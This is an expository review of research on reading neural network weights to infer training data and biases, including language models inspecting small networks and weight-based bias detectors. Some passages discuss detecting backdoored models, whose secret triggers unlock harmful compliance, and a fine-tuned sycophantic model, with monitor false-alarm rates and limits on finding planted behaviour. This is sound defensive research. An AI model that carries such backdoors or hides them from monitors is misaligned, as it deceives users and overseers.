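Zeng and colleagues trained an image generator on 2,749 photographs of flowers, and it produced new flowers, whereas HyperDiffusion, trained on the same number of networks, mostly produced copies. A few thousand networks may therefore be, in effect, a much smaller sample than a few thousand pictures. Applying this result to model zoos is an inference, because the study did not test readers. Zeng and colleagues also estimated how many variables are needed to describe the variation in each kind of data. One estimate was 11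 for MNIST images and 86 for the weights of MNIST classifiers, though they say it is unclear whether this difference explains the copying.

If a zoo covers the possible networks this thinly, a reader could again score well by matching near-duplicates and then fail on other networks. A bigger zoo may not prevent this, since another of the four methods learned from tens of thousands of training runs and still produced near copies. But a reader has to get only one fact right, rather than the thousands of weights a generator must produce. Unterthiner and colleagues' ResNet result suggests that a reader can learn something more general, at least when predicting accuracy.

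One of the experiments bears directly on readers because it tests the encoder that Hyper-Representations uses to summarise weights. Zeng and colleagues reordered the hidden units of trained networks and passed the original and reordered versions through the encoder and decoder. The rebuilt versions differed in accuracy by 6.0 percentage points on average, compared with 12.7 points between networks in the collection. The encoder had not fully learned to ignore the order of the units, even though its training had included reordered copies.

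### Handing the weights to a language model

A general-purpose language model might avoid the need for a model zoo. It already contains a lot of information about datasets, training methods and architectures, and it can answer in free text instead of choosing from a list. But the same information also lets it give plausible answers without using the weights.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read weights. It worked on networks it had not seen, but these were toy transformers of about 2,000 weights that came from the same generator as its training examples. Takehi and colleagues at MIT instead used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, without special training. Their 2026 post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reports that the model could identify from the weights of small networks which game one had learned to play, which shape another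 draws, and which language a third had learned from.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, summarises that post and repeats its tests with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. According to Kundu, Takehi and colleagues made one to four attempts at most tests and reported no grading rules or controls. Kundu made three to five attempts per network in most tests and wrote each experiment's grading rules before the first attempt. The game, control-task and shape tests also included untrained networks and copies of the trained networks with reordered hidden units. The prompts for these three tests always allowed "untrained" as an answer and never listed candidates.

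The table gives the results for the tests about the training data. The last column shows what Claude would have scored by naming the same game, task, shape or language every time.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | One fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari-style games | 4 of 4 | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Control tasks, first version | – | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Control tasks, second version | – | 6 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
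| Drawn shapes | 3 of 3 | 9 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Training language | 6 of 6 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, so it did not invent a task for every set of numbers. In the game test, it also got six of eight copies with reordered hidden units right, about the same rate as for the originals. But Claude seems to read a network row by row and column by column, and reordering the hidden units leaves the same values in each input's row and each output's column. Kundu therefore considers this control close to trivial for such a reader.

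### Games and remembered memory maps

The networks in the game test had learned by trial and error to play Breakout, Pong, Ms. Pac-Man or Freeway, so their training data were the situations that arose during play. They all had the same shape, with 13,586 weights, the 128 bytes of the Atari console's memory as input and 18 possible actions as output. Someone could therefore tell from the shape that a network played Atari, but not which game.

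Claude identified Pong and Freeway in all five attempts at each, Breakout in four, and Ms. Pac-Man in none. Its answers combined the actions the network favours, which it worked out from the output layer, with the memory bytes that have the largest weights in the first layer. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, every action that includes moving up had a positive output bias.

Kundu measured the size of the weights for every byte and confirmed that Claude had picked out the right ones. But Claude identified Pong and Breakout from those bytes by using published maps of where each game stores its data in memory, which it recalled from its training. In Breakout, for example, byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position. Claude also found the bytes that stood out in Ms. Pac-Man, but it had no map that fitted them and most often answered Breakout.

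A reader could therefore use the weights alone to find out which inputs matter in any game, but naming the game took outside information that exists only for documented games. Claude's stated confidence averaged 0.71 when it was right and 0.23 when it was wrong, so a user would have had some warning about Ms. Pac-Man.

### Control tasks and the shape of the network

For a second test, Kundu trained networks on four standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot), driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). These tasks have different numbers of inputs and actions, so Kundu gave all the networks the same shape by adding spare actions and inputs that were always zero.

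In the first version, that shape was eight inputs and four actions, which is also LunarLander's natural shape. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts on trained networks, including the reordered copies, so its perfect score on the real LunarLander network is not evidence that it read a signature in the weights. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was about 0.82.

Kundu calls this a design error and ran a second version with ten inputs and five actions, which matches none of the four tasks. Those dimensions do match a multi-agent game from another collection, and Claude named it in 21 of 28 attempts, though with less confidence.

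In the second version, seven of the 28 answers mentioned that some inputs seemed to be unused. All seven were correct, and the other 21 were wrong. The weights on an input that is always zero keep their starting values, as with the always-black corner pixels in the earlier example. In one attempt on the Acrobot network, Claude reasoned that these weights should still have the exact perpendicular arrangement that the initialisation gave them. It counted six inputs whose weights had changed and concluded that the task was Acrobot, which has six inputs.

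The MountainCar network could also be identified by the size of its input weights. In the first version, one input had weights as large as 17, while the other inputs' weights were at most 0.8. Claude inferred that the first input varies very little, since a network needs large weights to respond to small numbers. It identified that input as the car's speed, which stays within ±0.07. Claude made this connection in only two of five attempts.

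The weights thus contained traces of the data that were specific enough to identify a task, and Claude could use them, but in most attempts it either did not use them or explained them away. In the CartPole network, the spare actions duplicated the real ones, so some outputs were nearly identical. In the first version, Claude noticed this every time but mistook the outputs for LunarLander's two side engines.

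### Shapes and handwritten digits

The third test used diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. Kundu trained three models to draw on a grid of 16 by 16 pixels, one for filled circles, one for squares and one for triangles. Each had 28,000 weights and predicted the finished image directly, so the weights of its output layer can be laid out as small pictures.

Claude identified squares and triangles in four of five attempts each. It described straight edges correctly but did worse with curves. It scored one in five on the circle network, and that point was undeserved because the grading rules gave credit for a digit described as a large oval ring. Claude answered handwritten digits in all seven attempts on the circle network and its reordered copy. In one of them, it remarked that the strongest units "seem to trace a ring of varying size" but still answered digits.

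Across all trained networks and copies, 11 of Claude's 21 answers were digits. MNIST's handwritten digits are probably the best-known small grey images, which may be why Claude guessed them so often. Kundu also had Claude draw what the network would produce and used a program to match each drawing to a shape. The program could only choose circle, square or triangle, and it marked all 15 drawings for the original networks as correct, including a 3 and a 2, so its perfect score is not evidence that the drawings were right.

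### "English" fifteen times

The language test was the closest to a test of whether a language model's training text can be identified from its weights. Kundu trained three transformers that process text one character at a time, one on Python code, one on Japanese written in Latin letters (romaji), and one on English Wikipedia. Kundu then removed the parts that link the network to particular characters and gave Claude the middle layers, which had about 7.1 million weights. Claude could do any calculation on the weights but could not run the network.

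In all 15 attempts, five per network, it answered "English".

| Network trained on | Answered "English" | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Romaji | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| English | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Claude answered "English" for every network, so its score of 5 out of 15, or 33%, is not evidence of even a weak ability to read the language. It would have scored the same by giving that answer without opening the files. Kundu's rules for the game test guarded against this problem by counting a game as recognised only if Claude named it in at least three of five attempts on the right network and in at most 5 of 15 attempts on the others. "English" would fail such a check, since Claude also gave that answer in all ten attempts on the other two networks.

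The weights contained a usable clue. Claude estimated how many directions each network uses to tell characters apart, which roughly indicates how many characters are in regular use. It found about 75 to 100 directions for the Python network and 26 to 38 for the romaji and English networks. This makes sense because code constantly uses digits, brackets, underscores and other symbols that are rare in ordinary prose. The size of the full character set would have been a worse guide, because Python had 123 characters, romaji 81 and English 291. The English count is presumably so high because Wikipedia includes many rare foreign letters and symbols.

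Claude measured correctly but misinterpreted the result. It expected source code to use all of the roughly 95 standard keyboard characters often, and in the Python network it judged the decline from common to rare characters "too gradual for source code". It never considered romanised Japanese. If it had answered "Python" for any count above 50 and "English" otherwise, it would have scored 10 out of 15.

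That cut-off is easy to choose once the counts are known. The experiment also used only one network per language, so it is not yet known whether the gap between Python and the other two would persist with new random seeds. The count may be a signature of the training text, but this experiment alone does not establish that. Even if the gap persists, the count would separate code from prose but not romaji from English.

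### Finding the heads that copy

In the same attempts, Claude was much better at finding copying heads, also called induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If the text contains "AB" and later another "A", such a head attends to the earlier "B" and makes "B" more likely as the next character. To identify these heads among the 24 in each network, Kundu ran the full networks on random characters repeated twice and measured how strongly each head attended to the character it should copy. Exactly one head in each network passed the threshold.

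Claude included that head in its answer in all 15 attempts, and every head it named had a higher measured score than every head it left out. For the romaji network, it named only that head in all five attempts. For the other two networks, it usually added heads with much lower scores. It chose heads by multiplying weight matrices, including the query and key matrices, and checking which earlier heads supply the information that a copying head needs. This is an established method of analysing transformers, but the prompt did not suggest it.

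It also looked for heads that attend to the previous character, and found the right one in nine of ten attempts on the romaji and English networks. In the Python network, it always missed the strongest such head, which was in the third layer, because it assumed that these heads occur only in the first.

A copying head is defined by what the weights compute, so all the evidence for one is in the matrices. But the matrices don't contain the name of the language a network was trained on. To get from a count of 75 to "Python", a reader has to know what networks trained on Python usually look like, and Claude had probably seen few descriptions of that, if any.

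Finding a copying head is not evidence about the training data, since all three networks had one. The same kind of analysis helped Claude tell a sycophantic model from an honest one, but in that case Claude had both models to compare.

### Two models, two sets of networks

GPT-6 Astra's better results in the table may not mean that it reads weights better than Claude Opus 5.5, because the two models' game tests were quite different. The networks in Astra's test took the game as a board, and Ahmed (2026) notes in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that the prompt labelled the inputs as the player, moving objects, rewards, obstacles and the previous frame. With these labels, the first-layer weights can be read almost as a picture. The networks in Opus's test took bytes of memory, which had no labels and no position on a board.

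The shape and language tests were more alike, and Astra did clearly better on them, getting three out of three and six out of six. Without controls, it is hard to say how much of that came from the weights. Repeating one answer could not produce six correct answers across three languages, so they are better evidence than Claude's five out of 15. But the two groups trained their networks separately, and nobody has tested both models on the same networks.

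Kundu worked alone, training the networks, writing the rules and grading the answers. Kundu did not deposit the file of rules with anyone else, so readers have to trust that it was written beforehand. Each game, control task, shape and language had only one training run, so five attempts on one network show how consistently Claude reads that network, but not whether the pattern Claude relies on would appear in a second network trained on the same data. The largest network in these tests had about seven million weights, around a thousandth of the size of a small modern chatbot.

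### Familiar datasets and accurate arithmetic

In a separate test of Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each, Ahmed also found that Claude tended to name well-known datasets. Claude received all the weights as text, with no tools and no names of datasets or classes. It correctly named CIFAR-10 for two CIFAR-10 networks, with 90% and 92% confidence. But it also wrongly named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food, and it mistook a set of handwritten Japanese characters for MNIST. It also said that a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy had been trained on the animals in CIFAR-10.

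For CIFAR-10, the weights did support the answer. In CIFAR-10's usual numbering, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals, and the output weights of the two groups tend to have opposite signs. There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten outputs, so finding exactly this group is good evidence for CIFAR-10.

Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the new group from the weights and still answered CIFAR-10, now with 72% confidence. But it named the classes from memory, in their usual order, so it mistook output 2, which was now aeroplanes, for birds.

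In another control, Ahmed scrambled the values within each layer's arrays, which reduced the network's accuracy to 7.8%, no better than chance. Claude's best guess was again CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. Scrambling keeps the mean and spread of the weights, so some trace of the data could have survived. The results from the fast-food networks suggest a simpler explanation. A network that takes small colour images and has ten outputs looks like a CIFAR-10 network before anyone examines its weights. Most of Ahmed's results come from single attempts, and Claude also did the scoring, so they are best taken as support for Kundu's findings.

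Claude was more reliable at inferring how a network had been trained. Ahmed stopped training one network after three weight adjustments, and Claude inferred that there had been about three. It based this on the running averages that some layers keep of their inputs. With the usual settings, each step retains 90% of the old average, so after three steps 73% of the starting value remains. In Kundu's control-task test, Claude recognised the untrained networks by a similar calculation. A common initialisation draws each weight at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. With 64 inputs, the limits are ±0.125, and a layer whose weights fill that range without exceeding it has probably not been trained.

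## Whether weights can reveal a model's biases

A model is biased, in the sense used here, if it systematically treats groups of people, or cues in its input, differently because of an imbalance in its training. This is unrelated to a network's bias parameters, which are constants it adds to its sums. A model trained mostly on faces from one ethnic group may make more mistakes on faces from other groups. A model trained on pictures in which nearly every 3 is yellow may call any yellow digit a 3.

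The definition combines an imbalance in training with a difference in behaviour, but either can occur without the other. For example, a network trained on balanced data can make more mistakes on a group whose photographs are blurrier.

### Coloured digits and faces from three groups

Serna, DeAlcala and colleagues (2021) describe *IFBiD* as the first attempt to detect bias from a network's weights alone. The name stands for "inference-free bias detection" because the method never runs the network it examines. The detector is a meta-classifier, so the researchers first had to train many biased networks.

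Their first collection contains 48,000 networks that classify coloured digits. In the training images, each digit has a typical colour, and the colour of each image varies at random around it. The less the colours vary, the more reliably colour predicts the digit. Serna and colleagues trained 12,000 networks at each of four levels of variation. All the networks were over 99% accurate on their training images, but they did worse on images with random colours. The table gives their accuracy on the randomly coloured images, averaged over the ten digits.

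| Colour bias | Variance of the colours | Accuracy with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.05 | 84% |
| Low | 0.04 | 75% |
| High | 0.03 | 61% |
| Very high | 0.02 | 45% |

The second collection contains 36,000 networks that classify faces as male or female. The photographs come from DiveFace, a dataset with equal numbers of people from three broad groups, which the paper calls Asian, Black and Caucasian. Each network learned from a subset skewed towards one group. On average, the networks correctly classified about 89% of faces from that group and 80–83% from the other two. In both collections, the imbalance in the training data came with a difference in behaviour.

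The detector has a separate module for each layer of the network it examines. Each module uses learned weights to combine the input channels at each position of a filter, then keeps the largest result for that filter. It then combines these results and keeps the largest value across all the filters in the layer. If three filters score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 for some pattern, the module outputs 0.9, whatever order the filters are in. A final layer uses the outputs of all the modules to classify the type of bias.

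Taking the maximum makes the order of a layer's own filters irrelevant, but not the order of its input channels, which depends on the filters in the previous layer. The first layer doesn't have this problem, because its input channels are red, green and blue in every network. That may help the detector find colour bias, which one would expect to affect the first layer's weights.

In their workshop slides, Serna, DeAlcala and colleagues (2022) give exact scores for this detector and for a simpler one that takes the weights as a flat list.

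| Question | Chance | Flat list | Layer modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high or very low colour bias? | 50% | 96.5% | 99.7% |
| Which of the four levels of colour bias? | 25% | 41.5% | 71.5% |
| Which ethnic group did the training favour? | 33% | 60.8% | 83.6% |

The networks in each collection shared an architecture and started from random weights, and the networks used to test the detector had learned from different images than the networks used to train it. The difference between the groups is therefore a signature of the training data. For the easiest question, the best designs reached about 90% with only 100 example networks.

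The detector may respond to traces of particular colours rather than to colour bias in general, because every digit network apparently learned the same ten pairings of digit and colour. It also works only on networks with exactly the same architecture as its examples.

Neither collection, as Serna and colleagues describe it, includes networks trained on balanced data, which is a more serious gap for anyone who wants to use such a detector. Even the networks with "very low" bias lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy when the colours became random, and every gender network favours one group. The scores therefore show how well the detector tells one bias from another, but not how often it would wrongly flag a fair network as biased.

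### Running the network instead

The same laboratory had earlier tried to detect bias from activations, the values a network computes as it runs. *InsideBias* (Serna, Peña and colleagues, 2020) is based on the observation that a network responds more weakly, especially in its last layers, to faces from groups that were rare in its training data.

For each layer, their method averages every filter's output over the positions in the image and takes the largest of these averages. It divides the result by the largest value in any layer, so that different networks are comparable, and calculates it separately for each group of people. If λ_k is the result for group k, the activation ratio is

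Λ = (smallest λ_k) / (largest λ_k).

If the three groups have values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in the last convolutional layer, the ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.63. The method calls a network biased if the ratio is below a chosen threshold. It needs no collection of example networks, and the researchers report that 15 face images were enough. But someone has to label those images by group and run the network on them.

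The early evidence for this method was thin, since the face experiments used only eight networks, four for each of two architectures. In each set of four, three networks were trained with 90% of the images from one group and 5% from each of the others, and the fourth was trained with equal shares. IFBiD later tested the method on 6,000 gender-classification networks, using 60 images, and compared it with the weight detector and with a support vector machine that takes all the weights as one list. The table gives the percentage of biased networks that each method detected.

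| Method | Asian-skewed | Black-skewed | Caucasian-skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBiD (weights) | 95% | 79% | 79% |
| Support vector machine (weights) | 71% | 30% | 26% |
| InsideBias (activations) | 23% | 86% | 3% |

InsideBias, the activation test, beats the weight detector on the Black-skewed networks but detects almost no bias in the Caucasian-skewed ones. If each method had to name the favoured group, guessing in fixed proportions without examining the network would give scores that add up to 100% across the groups. InsideBias's scores add up to 112%, so it may mostly have given the same answer, possibly because some faces produce stronger activations in these networks whichever group the training favoured. That would break the assumption behind the method.

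The weight detector was trained on 30,000 labelled networks of the same design and InsideBias on none, so the comparison does not show that weights contain more information about bias than activations do. The choice of method also affects the results, since the support vector machine had the same examples as the weight detector and still did poorly on two of the three groups.

### Three tests side by side

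*Unraveling Machine Behavior by Multi-Level Bias Analysis and Detection* (Serna, Morales and Fierrez, 2026) extends both methods and adds a third, each of which examines a different part of the network. The study uses more than 127,000 networks trained on DiveFace and on coloured digits.

| Test | What it examines | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceBias | The network's representation of each image just before the final classification layer | A running network and images labelled by group |
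| ActivationBias | How strongly the filters respond to each group | A running network and images labelled by group |
| WeightBias | The weights | Many example networks with known biases |

SpaceBias describes how images neighbour one another in the representation. It compares these descriptions between groups with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 70% of one group's values lie below some point but only 40% of another's do, the gap at that point is 0.3. ActivationBias replaces the fixed threshold of InsideBias with the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values from one group tend to be higher than those from another. WeightBias extends IFBiD and still uses a second network trained to recognise biased ones.

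The study also varied how skewed the training data were. As the data approached balance, the differences inside the networks shrank smoothly, and so did the tests' ability to detect them. This is evidence that the tests respond to the imbalance itself, because an unrelated quirk of the biased networks would probably not fade at the same rate. The result is less encouraging for practical use, because someone who has already tried to balance a dataset will mostly be left with mild imbalances, which the tests detect least well.

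Even when accurate, the tests can also disagree because they measure different things. The weight detector's labels are based on a network's training data, not its behavior, so by that standard it would be correct to flag a network that learned from skewed data but treats the groups alike. The other two tests measure how the network responds to members of each group, so they could pass that network and flag one that was trained on balanced data but responds unevenly. Neither kind of test measures the gap in accuracy between groups, which is what matters to the people in the photographs.

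### A sycophantic model and an honest one

Kundu's test is the most direct one for language models. It examines sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Sycophancy fits the definition of bias used here because the user's suggestion is a cue that always matched the target answer in the sycophantic models' training, much as colour indicated the digit.

Kundu made three pairs of models by fine-tuning Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, on multiple-choice questions, arithmetic and capital cities. Each question included a hesitant suggestion from the user. In each pair, an honest model learned to give the correct answer and a sycophantic model learned to give the suggested one. Both were trained on the same questions in the same order with the same random seed, and Kundu froze the token embeddings, which also serve as the output layer. On 462 test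 questions, the sycophantic models always agreed with the user, while the honest ones agreed with wrong suggestions 16–23% of the time.

Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of both models, labelled X and Y at random, plus the shared embeddings and the vocabulary. As in the language test, it could not run the models. Kundu asked which model was sycophantic and where in the network the two differed. In a second phase, Claude could also request attention patterns, which show how much each token draws on the others, for up to 15 texts of its own. Claude had two attempts at each pair in each phase.

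| | Weights only | With attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Average confidence | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Named head passed the check | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Claude examined the weights and noted that the size of the difference between the models could not show which was sycophantic and which was honest. It then calculated how strongly each attention head copies answer labels, such as "A" or "3", compared with random tokens. Late heads in one model copied labels much more strongly than those in the other. Claude took this as a sign of sycophancy, because a sycophantic model has to repeat the letter the user suggested. It was only moderately confident, because an honest model also has to output a letter.

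If the answers were independent, getting six out of six correct would happen by chance once in 64 tries (p = 0.016). But the two attempts at each pair gave the same head, so they were hardly independent. Counting each pair once gives three out of three, which would happen by chance once in eight tries (p = 0.125). The result is promising, but the test needs more pairs.

The locations Claude named are more doubtful. Kundu fixed the check in advance and ran it on 200 new questions. A head passed if its attention to the suggestion was at least twice as high in the sycophantic model as in the honest one, and at least 0.10 higher. The heads that Claude named from the weights attended to the suggestion at about 0.08 in the sycophantic models and 0.01–0.03 in the honest ones, so they met the first condition but failed the second. The heads it named with the help of attention patterns ranked first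 or second among all 72 by this measure.

Claude identified the right model each time, but its explanation remains unconfirmed. Claude claimed that the late heads copy labels, whereas this check measures where heads attend, so failing it does not prove the claim wrong. Disabling those heads to see whether the sycophancy disappears would settle the matter, but Kundu did not do this.

The task was easier than an audit because exactly one of the two models was known to be sycophantic, and Claude could compare it with an honest twin. The sycophantic model only had to copy a suggestion, often a single letter or digit, which should be unusually visible in the weights. The honest models also performed at chance on the multiple-choice questions, so the contrast was between copying and not copying rather than between flattery and good reasoning. In the original study by Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6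 Astra failed all four attempts from weights alone but succeeded on all three pairs with attention patterns. Kundu's method of scoring the heads requires the embeddings, and it is unclear whether Astra had them.

### The largest changes from fine-tuning

An auditor without a sycophantic twin may still have the base model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the difference between the base and fine-tuned weights to look for behaviours that fine-tuning added, without specifying them in advance.

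For a weight matrix W and an input a from inside the network, fine-tuning changes the output by

W_tuned a − W_base a = ΔW a.

The singular vectors of ΔW with the largest singular values are the directions in which this change is greatest. Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices per layer. They run ordinary text through the fine-tuned model and record the cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They count text as unusual if its similarity to any direction falls outside the usual range.

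Each unusual text widens the range, so false alarms become rarer. If n texts arrive in random order, the latest has a 2/n chance of being the highest or lowest so far on a given direction. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For a model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer, this bound is about 0.26% after a million texts.

The method did well on backdoors, hidden instructions that make a model comply with harmful requests whenever a secret trigger appears. In eight of nine setups, it flagged 93–100% of the conversations that contained the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged 67% of the conversations with the trigger, although the paper's text gives 93–100% for all nine setups. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower figure to trigger words that also occurred in the ordinary text, and detection was much better in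 a repeat with other words.

It also flagged 36–95% of conversations about topics that three models had supposedly unlearned. For one of these models, changing the activations along the directions restored 77% of its original performance on a biology test, which shows that the directions affect behaviour. Kundu's test lacks this kind of intervention.

The open-ended part of the study comes closest to a bias audit. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest, and GPT-5.1 summarised what these had in common. The table shows how many directions had a summary containing each keyword.

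| Keyword | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 | 61 | 67 |
| Mathematics or formula | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| Step (as in step-by-step answers) | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Politics | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 3 | 5 | 1 |

They checked some of these findings against the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. On 30 competition mathematics problems, Qwen used the word "first", a sign of step-by-step reasoning, in 77% of its answers, Llama in 70% and OLMo in 30%. Of all the traits they found, Qwen's political one is the closest to a bias in the everyday sense. Its political directions mostly concerned Chinese political essays, and its answers on questions such as Taiwan reflect the Chinese government's position.

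However, the number of directions linked to a behaviour is only a rough guide to how often a model shows it. OLMo has fewer emoji directions than Llama but uses emojis four times as often. Since OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, Zhong and Raghunathan could also compare the directions with the data. Political content made up 1.7–3.7% of the examples but appeared in none of the directions, while material about Midjourney made up about 0.1% and appeared in three. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a topic may not change behaviour enough to show up in the directions. If so, the largest directions reflect what fine-tuning changed most rather than what the data contained, and they could easily miss a modest prejudice learned from a few thousand examples.

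The method also needs text to interpret the directions it finds in the weights, and Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that they can find a behaviour only if the text they use brings it out. If a model gave worse advice to people with certain names, they would find this only if those names occurred in the conversations and somebody noticed the pattern. None of their experiments tested whether a model treats groups of people differently. They also tried using the singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights directly, without a base model, and detection ranged from perfect for some models to near random for others.

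### How often an alarm is right

The probability that a flagged model is biased depends on how common biased models are, as well as on the detector's accuracy. Suppose 5% of models are biased, and a detector flags 90% of the biased ones (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the unbiased ones (its specificity). Among 10,000 models, 500 are biased, and the detector flags 450 of them. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 unbiased models. Only 450 of the 925 flagged models, or 49%, are biased.

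In general, if p is the share of biased models,

share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

The table keeps the sensitivity at 90% and varies the other two numbers.

| Biased models | Specificity | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 5% | 95% | 49% |
| 1% | 95% | 15% |
| 5% | 99% | 83% |

The first row resembles laboratory conditions, where researchers train equal numbers of each kind of network. The same detector would be wrong about half the time in a population where bias is uncommon. Nobody can do this calculation for the detectors in the IFBiD paper, because their specificity is unknown without networks trained on balanced data.

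A clean result is more dependable. In the example, the detector clears 9,075 models, of which only 50 are biased. A cleared model therefore has a 99.4% chance of being unbiased, though the chance was already 95% before the test.

False alarms are a bigger problem when a monitor judges each message separately. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a backdoor trigger, a monitor that catches every trigger but also flags 0.5% of ordinary conversations will raise about 50 false alarms for each real one.

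Researchers therefore need to measure false alarms directly. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) studies detectors that look for bias in the activations of six language models, and measures false alarms by running its whole procedure on cases built to contain no bias. Researchers could test a weight detector the same way, using several hundred networks trained on balanced data with different seeds and slightly different settings.

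### What weights add to testing behaviour

Researchers can also look for bias by testing how a model behaves, but in the IFBiD paper, Serna and colleagues argue that the result depends on the test images. In their example, a gender classifier is 99% confident about one man and 87% confident about another from a different ethnic group. The gap looks like ethnic bias, but another photograph shows that glasses caused it. A detector that examines the model's weights uses no test images, so it avoids this source of error.

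But the detector learned from networks trained on labelled photographs, and flaws in those photographs could affect it just as much. If more people in one group wore glasses, networks skewed towards that group might carry traces of glasses, and the detector could learn to rely on those traces. Serna and colleagues warn of hidden confounders in the training of the biased networks.

Anyone who has the labelled photographs can also measure the bias directly. The Black-skewed gender networks were right 89.4% of the time on Black faces and 82.0% on Asian faces, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. With 1,000 test photographs per group, chance would typically move the measured gap by about 1.6 points, so the difference would be clear. The direct test also measures the size of the gap, and it requires 2,000 photographs and one network, whereas the weight detector required 30,000 networks. For the coloured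 digits, changing the colours of the test images is enough to reveal the bias.

Weight inspection is more useful where good test inputs are hard to get, for example because privacy rules may prevent an auditor from collecting photographs labelled by ethnicity. It could also help a website that hosts thousands of related models to screen them all and test only the suspicious ones. Testing the flagged models also eases the base-rate problem. If a behavioural test with the same error rates follows each of the 925 alarms in the example, it will flag 405 of the biased models and about 24 of the unbiased ones, so 94% of the models flagged twice will be biased. This assumes that the two tests make errors independently, which is more plausible when one uses weights and the other uses behaviour.

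Testers can also miss behaviour that depends on a secret trigger, because they would have to guess the trigger to see it. A monitor built from the weight difference can detect the trigger when somebody uses it. However, theorists have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours cannot be found by any efficient inspection.

### Why a detector needs examples of the bias

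*A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (2022) distinguishes testing a model for a suspected bias from discovering biases that nobody has named. The IFBiD detector can only test for suspected biases because, like the dataset classifiers described earlier, it chooses from a fixed list of answers. In their slides, Serna and colleagues list the automatic discovery of relevant attributes as an open problem.

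More data of the same kind would not remove this limitation, because all training leaves differences in the weights, and the weights alone don't show which differences reflect a bias. A network that relies on colour to recognise ripe fruit and one that relies on colour to recognise digits may have similar filters. Only the second is biased, because a digit's colour is unrelated to which digit it is. To tell the two apart, a detector needs either examples that people have labelled or a person to interpret what it finds.

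Some methods need less labelling but require extra data. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) looks for misleading cues in image classifiers using a separate set of audit images, which have ordinary class labels but no labels for the bias. On coloured digits, the cues it recovers closely match the colours the researchers built in. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is linked to gender, the results are harder to interpret, probably because signs of gender are spread across the whole face.

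Whether an audit detects a bias can depend on the images it uses. In one test of the method in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, a classifier of coloured digits had learned to associate the digit 3 with yellow, but the 3s in the audit images were mostly red. The method found no misleading cue for that digit.

*Fairness Pruning* (2026) describes a method for language models that can use both activations and weights. To find units that respond to demographic differences, the method runs pairs of contrasting prompts and averages the absolute difference in each unit's activation over all pairs. It can combine this score with a measure of the unit's general importance, calculated from the unit's largest and smallest weights. The weights help to show which units the model can do without, but the method still has to run prompts that mention demographic groups to find which units respond to them.
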